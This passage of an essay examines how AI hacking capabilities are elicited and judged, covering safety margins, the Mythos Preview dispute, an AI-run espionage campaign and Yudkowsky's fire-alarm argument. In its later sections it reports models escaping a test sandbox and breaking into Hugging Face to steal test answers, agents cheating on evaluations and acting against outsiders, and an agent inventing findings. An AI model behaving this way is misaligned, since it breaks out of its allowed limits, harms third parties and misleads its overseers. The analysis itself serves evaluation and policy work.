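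The outcome depends on how much elicitation the company did in its own test. If its harness was already worth a factor of two, the estimate of 4C accounts for that. The new harness then adds only a factor of 5/2, or 2.5, and the model stays below the threshold. A company that does less elicitation therefore needs a larger margin.

The margin has to cover more than better harnesses. Users may also give the model more tokens than the evaluators did, especially as prices fall, and some can train the model further. If these gains multiply, a 2.5-fold gain from a harness and a twofold gain from a larger token budget make a fivefold gain, which exceeds a fourfold margin that would have covered either alone. The margin must also allow for errors in the test itself, such as those from having only ten attempts.

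Training compute is a questionable unit for safety margins, because a harness may help a lot with hacking, where an agent can run its code and see what happens, but hardly at all with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks. A company would do better to set a separate margin for each kind of harm and express it in the units of the test, such as the number of steps an agent still can't complete.

A margin also shrinks as techniques improve. If new techniques multiply a model's equivalent compute by g each year, a margin of M lasts ln(M)/ln(g) years. A fourfold margin lasts two years if g is 2 and about seven months if g is 10. This assumes steady improvement, but integration can bring a large gain in a day, so companies should retest older models whenever a new harness greatly raises scores elsewhere, as well as on a fixed schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,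 Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about safeguards, which may need updating when harnesses improve even if the model stays the same.

Retesting is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, and anyone can run the model in a harness built after its release. The safety margin for such a model has to cover everything people may build around it for as long as the model matters.

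That period may be short, because an old model adds little danger once a better one is freely available. But in July 2026 AISI reported that recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found that this was effective in models of proteins, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

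### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a "substantial leap". In one experiment, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

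In another test, with about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, Anthropic graded each crash by severity from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets that had all the latest fixes.

Anthropic searched for unknown flaws with the same simple harness it had used in earlier searches, so the comparison comes close to isolating the better model's contribution, which was large. It doesn't show what older models could have done in a better harness. Outsiders also had trouble checking the rest of Anthropic's claims, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. Anthropic did hire security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

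#### AISLE's reply

Within two days Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, argued in a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that "the moat is the system, not the model" (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors). AISLE took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models in a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, was harder. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another part of it.

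Fort acknowledged that AISLE had not tested whether these models could find the flaws in a full codebase or build a working exploit. Many people who cited the test left this out. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, whose author has worked in security testing, adds that AISLE's request about the OpenBSD code contained a strong hint about where the flaw was.

A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models and published the results. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

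Error rates like these would make a model useless on its own. If one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) in every 1,000 had a serious flaw, a scan of 1,000 functions would produce one correct report and about 666 false ones. Repaired code looks much like flawed code, so the error rate on ordinary code is probably lower, but even a rate of 5% would give reviewers 50 false reports for each real one. Fort took the result as further evidence for his view, because the rest of the system has to filter out these errors. That is reasonable, but it also means his first test left out one of the hardest parts of the job.

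#### Semgrep's test

Semgrep, another security company, asked how much the isolated code had helped. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the single function that contained the flaw. Each model had eight tries at each task. For the three flagship models, the table gives the number of tries in which the main finding was at least partly the right one:

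| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The models hardly ever found the flaws when given a whole file, but two of the three found them almost every time when given a single function. Few of these answers were complete, and the scoring was strict. In seven of its eight tries at the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function, but only after naming the wrong one.

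So most of the difficulty lay in the search. In AISLE's first test, people who already knew the answer had done the searching. AISLE soon published a harness that can do some of it automatically. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes using the harness to run GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, over a codebase file by file. According to *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, this found the FreeBSD flaw again for less than $100. AISLE did not claim to have found the harder OpenBSD flaw this way. When clearbluejar tried the same harness with two downloadable models, both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a rerun cast doubt on that.

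#### Evidence from real software

Results from projects that used Mythos Preview are mixed. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Curl's developers had already checked their code with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. But Fort later said that AISLE's system had searched curl after Mythos Preview and found six more flaws. If so, AISLE's better system found flaws that Mythos Preview, the better model, had missed.

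Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes building exploits from finding flaws, two abilities that people in the dispute often conflated. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (margin of error 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Older models might also have found many of these flaws with that much more spending.

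Some of the disagreement came from confusing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says that several testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it later.

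In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested Mythos on 144 known flaws of a different kind, which let one user reach another's data. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), and 14 of the other 16 setups in the main comparison found more. But Mythos was available only in Anthropic's own security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its results by a different method. It is more informative to compare one model across harnesses. The share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses. The share found by different models in a plain setup varied by a factor of 5.7, from 6.7% to 38.2%. On these figures, the harness and the model matter about equally, although Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more.

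#### Who deserves the credit?

Every company in the dispute reached the conclusion that suited its business. Anthropic sells access to its models. AISLE and Semgrep sell security systems that can use anyone's model, and would lose customers if one model could do the whole job. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who dismissed Mythos Preview as marketing and cited AISLE's test, advises AISLE. These interests don't make the measurements wrong. AISLE published its full transcripts, and Semgrep kept its own product out of the main tables. But the findings of AISI and Epoch AI deserve more weight, because neither organization sells models or security products.

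The improvement in building exploits came mainly from the model. Anthropic's harness stayed much the same while the number of successes rose from 2 to 181, and AISI and Epoch AI also found a clear improvement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say this ability worried Anthropic most, and AISLE had not tested it. In finding flaws, how the system narrows the search and filters its reports matters too much to credit the model alone. To separate the model's contribution from the system's, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and several cheaper models in both Anthropic's harness and AISLE's, with the same budget and without hints.

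If Fort is right, AISLE's test is a reason to worry more about other models, although people often cited it as a reason to worry less about Mythos Preview. Restricting access to one model protects the public only if attackers need that model. If a cheap model in a good system can do the same work, evaluators who test small models without a harness are missing what attackers could already do with models available for download.

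The dispute also doesn't fit the idea that practitioners underrate integration. AISLE's staff know the parts of these systems as well as anyone, and they claimed more for integration than their first experiment could support. People who build such systems for a living may have learned what integration adds, or they may have a reason to exaggerate it.

### When elicitation overstates the danger

Testing many harnesses can also lead an evaluator to overestimate a model's capabilities. Suppose a team tries 20 harnesses on the same 50 tasks, each with a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 42% by luck alone. A team that reports only this score will overstate the success rate by about 12 points.

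The standard remedy is to develop the harness on some tasks and measure it on others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for development and keeping the rest for the final score. It calls skipping this split one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. However, a smaller final test gives a less precise score. With only 25 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction.

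Agents can also inflate a score by cheating, for example by finding the answer in a file the evaluators left behind. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI has counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, that happens 72% of the time. The 72% figure is fair for an attacker who can try again without anyone noticing, but 10% is much more realistic if the first failure sets off an alarm. AISI stresses that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

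The attacker's skill also matters. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* proposes matching the elicitation to different attackers' technical ability, knowledge of the field and computing budget. A group like the one behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 can build a good harness, but most lone amateurs can't. The gap between test results and what people can do in practice may be even wider in biology, since novices with AI did no better in the laboratory trial than novices with only the internet.

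But attackers' skills can change too. Someone may publish a good harness that amateurs can install in minutes, as happened with OpenClaw for personal assistants. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. An evaluator should therefore report one figure for what the likely attackers could do now, to help judge today's danger, and another for the most that anyone could get from the model, to help set the margin.

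### What rules and companies require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose risks to society as a whole, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least as good as the state of the art and that minimise underestimation. The methods must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. The code's examples of methods include harnesses, tools, further training and larger budgets.

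This wording covers both kinds of error, and "state of the art" means the standard should rise as harnesses improve. It also leaves a lot to interpretation, because experts may disagree about which harness is best, as the Mythos dispute showed. In a template based on the code, METR (2025) also asks for "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they should be. The code is optional, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

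California's SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company will find and control severe risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. If the framework promises little about elicitation, the state therefore has few grounds to fine the company for doing it poorly.

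Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would reach 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition it is hard to say how large a margin should be. The scores reflect written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they have promised.

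The Future of Life Institute reviewed what eight companies had reported about elicitation in their tests as of November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods. All three gave models tools in tests of hacking ability and allowed repeated attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested versions of their models trained to help even with dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide an ability. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though these companies may have done some without reporting it.

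Even the better reports make it hard to judge how much effort a company made. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned harnesses, prompts and further training "where relevant", in the institute's words, but did not specify which tests used which method. A company could truthfully report that it had used a harness whether it spent an afternoon or three months on it.

Companies could make that effort visible by adapting AISI's current practice. AISI tests the most advanced models with several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats it as a lower bound. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test, the point beyond which more computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Companies could similarly report a score for each successive version of a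 harness and the hours of engineering behind it. A regulator could then see whether the last month of work had raised the score by 1 point or by 15, and so whether the company had stopped too early.

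## How should practitioners' warnings, and their silence, be read?

In November 2025 Anthropic warned that hackers had used its coding agent to run most of an espionage campaign, and security specialists replied that the hackers' tools were old. Few people who followed the exchange could inspect the attack or the system behind it, so they had to judge the warning by who gave it, what it claimed and what the critics disputed.

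### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group had built a harness that connected Claude Code to network scanners, password crackers and other open-source programs that security testers use. After an operator entered a target, the agent mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found, pausing at a few points for a person's approval. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

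Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also reported that the agent often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results. Anthropic acknowledged that the parts were not new, writing that the group's own engineering "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

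The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes both him and Anthropic's answers. He and other critics made several complaints at once, and each needs different evidence.

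Indicators of compromise are traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The Stack quotes several security professionals who saw little value in a threat report without them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. That helps the recipients, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word. The complaint would have been just as fair if the attackers had invented every tool they used, so it has no bearing on integration.

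Other critics doubted that the agent had done so much by itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said that people had supervised the critical decisions and that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Klein conceded part of this, telling CyberScoop that people had built the harness, which he called the hardest part, and that the operation was not fully automatic.

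Both sides could be right, because Anthropic's percentage covers only the attacks. Suppose the group spent 300 hours building its harness, and the attacks then took 1,000 hours of work, of which the agent did 85%. People did the other 150 hours of attack work and the 300 hours of building, which is 450 of 1,300 hours, or 35%. If the group reuses the harness for ten times as many attacks, the human share falls to 17%.

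According to The Stack, Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Such a motive would be a reason to ask for better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the agent did what Anthropic described.

### Does it matter that the tools were old?

Only the complaint about old tools concerns integration, and it is right that the tools were not new. Anthropic had said much the same, and MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, later matched the campaign's steps to techniques in it.

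Some critics went further and judged the capability itself. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that independent researchers thought agents did not automate attacks much more effectively than decades-old tools. Nobody outside Anthropic could test this for the campaign itself. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, pointed out that the public didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done.

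Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten. If so, the low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose one person working by hand can attack three organisations and gets into 40% of them, or about one. With an agent that does the work of ten people, the same person can attack 30 and get into about four, even with a success rate of only 13%.

Existing detections may also work less well against the combined tools than against each tool alone. Anthropic recorded several operations a second at the campaign's peak, and an alert helps little if the security team reads it the next morning. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the frightening part was how far the AI had orchestrated them.

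Anthropic later looked for this effect in 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the espionage group scored 100. The group had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores.

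A list of techniques therefore seems a poor guide to what an attacker can do. But the score gives points for using an agent and for the damage done, so a group that broke into government agencies with an agent was bound to score highly. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had rated the damage without knowing how each attacker worked.

The critics are an imperfect test of the familiarity hypothesis because most were security specialists who knew the hacking tools very well but did not necessarily build agents. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what "nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He was reasoning from his own frustrating experience with models, and the attackers may have had a better harness.

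Others who knew the parts had anticipated the combination. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar system that automated much of a ransomware attack. Anthropic had also expected such abilities to grow, though it wrote that how quickly they had grown at scale stood out.

### What 2026 showed

Early in 2026 the official view was still close to the critics'. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI could help with many stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long attack by itself. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists the failures the report described: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors.

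AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for hacking tasks in November 2025, then cut it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. In June, the British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) called the new models a "step-change" in hacking ability, but warned that tests on artificial networks give only a limited understanding of what happens on real ones.

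Real incidents followed within weeks. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and then used stolen credentials. On 28 July AISI found that agents in its hacking test had acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs.

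The claim that agents can't carry out a multi-step attack without a person was out of date eight months after the critics made it. They may still have been right about November 2025, because the models had improved a great deal since then. Their claim about detection held up in one case, since Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

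The computer scientist Toby Murray rightly argued at the time, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that even people who thought AI hacking was weak would be foolish to assume it would stay weak.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Practitioners who dismiss a system make a claim that readers can check, but before many jumps most practitioners say nothing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced a well-known argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky against treating such silence as reassurance. Yudkowsky works at MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

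Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

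"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is near, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the end. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Most experts know less than the people on the leading project, and they judge difficulty by this year's tools, even though better tools may soon let a student do in a week what once took a whole research community.

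Yudkowsky anticipates the familiarity hypothesis in one passage, where he says leading researchers will accept that AGI is near when an AI impresses them in ways that still feel magical, rather than in ways they know how to engineer. By that standard, a system built from known components could never alarm researchers who understand them.

One reader of the essay, who thought AGI was further off, objected that the absence of visible progress is still evidence, although weak. This is right as a matter of probability, because silence is uninformative only if experts are exactly as likely to stay silent when a jump is coming as when it isn't.

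Another reader compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. Someone who gives that answer each time is well calibrated, but will look badly wrong just before the 1 comes up. So Wright's and Fermi's mistakes alone don't show bias. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

A third reply is that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so they could also agree on a sign in advance and practise responding to it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed such signs and called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. A critic in *New article from Oren Etzioni* answered that too little time might remain once the signs had appeared. Such signs also have a poor record. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing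 test and making art among the feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since achieved them, but people did not widely agree that an alarm had sounded.

Capability jumps from integration are smaller than AGI and happen repeatedly, so in principle someone could count how many jumps practitioners warned about and how many warnings came to nothing. Nobody can learn from experience how often experts warn of AGI, because it would arrive only once.

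### How much is silence worth?

An example with invented numbers shows why both counts matter. Suppose a reader believes there is a 20% chance of a capability jump in the next year. Practitioners warn before 70% of jumps and give a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 100 such years, they would warn before 14 of the 20 jumps and give 8 false alarms in the other 80 years. A jump would follow 14 of the 22 warnings, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 64%. Of the 78 silent years, 6 would bring a jump, so silence should lower the estimate to 8%.

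Now suppose that the jumps come from integration and practitioners underrate it, so that they warn before only 30% of them. The table shows what happens to the reader's estimate, depending on the false alarms:

| Practitioners | Jumps they warn about | False alarms | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 70% | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| Underrate integration, same false alarms | 30% | 10% | 16% | 43% |
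| Underrate integration, fewer false alarms | 30% | 3% | 15% | 71% |
| No bias, but half can't speak publicly | 35% | 5% | 15% | 64% |

With the bias, silence offers little reassurance because it barely lowers the estimate from 20%. A warning from such reluctant people isn't necessarily stronger evidence than one given without the bias. Its strength depends on the ratio of true warnings to false alarms, as rates, which is 7 without the bias (70% to 10%) and only 3 with it (30% to 10%). The bias strengthens a warning only if it reduces the false alarm rate by a larger factor than the true warning rate. In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 4.3%. At 3%, the ratio is 10, and a warning raises the estimate to 71%.

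False alarms might well become less common, since someone who finds familiar parts unimpressive should raise fewer alarms, true or false. But nobody has measured either rate. Forecasting tournaments don't provide them, because participants have to answer every question, while practitioners choose when to speak.

The last row of the table describes practitioners who see jumps coming but often can't say so, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement. If this suppresses true and false alarms equally, a warning is still as strong a sign of a coming jump as it would otherwise be. But silence loses most of its value as evidence, because a reader can't tell whether the experts didn't notice a jump coming or noticed it and kept quiet.

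The example also treats practitioners as a single person, when the leading companies employ thousands. Suppose 1,000 of them each have a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 99.3%. A warning from one employee is therefore weak evidence, even if each employee is very reliable. The share who give the warning is more informative, provided they have not all reacted to the same news.

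### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. The text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then advance faster than humans can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

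The letter resembles the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come, at least in purpose. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) preserved the signatures and all 70 public comments from the first day. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps "establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people in every lab could see that the others agreed.

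Many of the signers build these systems. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, the head of pretraining at Anthropic and Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code and so knows as much about harnesses as almost anyone. Others work in safety, sales or recruiting. The list had 1,134 names on the first day, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. According to an early tally that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, or may not have seen the letter yet.

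Signing the letter is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks a jump is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote that deliberate pacing might never be necessary. It is reasonable to support an option that will probably not be needed, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for this softness, while thezvi thought the softness allowed so many people to sign.

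The signers' interests are mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing, though nearly a quarter of the first day's signers stayed anonymous. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Their agreement makes a ploy by a single company unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shared self-interest. The leading companies could all benefit from rules that are harder on newcomers, though they could also all lose from rules that limit their best products.

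The signatures also came only a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. At least one signer, Walker Smith of Meta, cited the break-in as a reason. It alarmed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, too. He said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For a reader who has already become more worried because of the break-in, the signatures aren't fully independent evidence.

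None of the 70 comments mentions harnesses, and hardly any point to integration. Most concern automated research, competition and speed. An anonymous Meta employee comes closest, writing that people have exaggerated the security abilities of the best models, but that moderately good ones, working around the clock as agents, could attack poorly protected hospitals and schools. In this view, the danger comes from combining ordinary models with known weaknesses, because attacks used to be limited by the supply of human labour.

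Some signers may be describing integration without using the word. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude instructions and it runs experiments for him. Better models must explain much of that change, but it also depends on connecting them to the company's code and computers. Three other signers said the pace had surprised them, including Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities. They didn't say whether new models or new combinations had surprised them, so their comments support the view that people underestimate AI in general but don't help test the narrower hypothesis.

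### Resignations and other protests

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He had helped build AI models by working on pretraining, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. He was not warning that people had underrated a combination of known parts.

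According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. His warning is hard to dismiss as marketing, since it cost him money and brought his former employer no obvious gain. Giving up the equity shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer, perhaps just as sincere, who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

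Newport was more struck by the people who agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. An employee who says this about his own company's technology is not obviously serving its interests. But forecasters can't build a track record with this kind of estimate as they can with forecasts about next year's tests, because it covers ten years and nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

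Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If that is true, public statements understate what insiders believe, as in the last row of the table. An anonymous survey of staff could check this. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without attracting the same attention, so the attention Coxon's warning received is no guide to its accuracy.

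Other departures and protests involve no judgement about capability. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics team in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a staff letter against using models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. People can object to those uses whether or not the models are improving quickly.

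Several safety leaders left OpenAI in the summer, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Several exits from safety teams may signal trouble, but people also leave for money, rest or a better job. Unless they give a reason, a reader should treat their leaving much like silence.

### Questions to ask

A reader who meets a new warning or dismissal can ask the following questions:

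- Is the claim about the parts or about what the system can do? If an expert says only that nothing is new, ask what the system will be able to do in a year.
- What would prove the speaker wrong, and by when? Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two replied. The same question works in reverse for someone who gives a warning: what is the most modest thing that AI will do by then and can't do now?
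- Has the speaker used the whole system, or only its parts, and how recent was the version?
- How often has this person, or this group, warned before, and how often did nothing follow?
- What does the speaker gain or lose by saying this? It helps to imagine the opposite statement and ask whether the same person could have made it without losing a job, a customer or an argument.
- Does the statement contain anything the public didn't already know, or is it a reaction to the week's news?
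- If experts are silent, would they have known, and could they have spoken? The silence of people who have tested a system and are free to publish the results is real reassurance. The silence of people who have never seen it is not.
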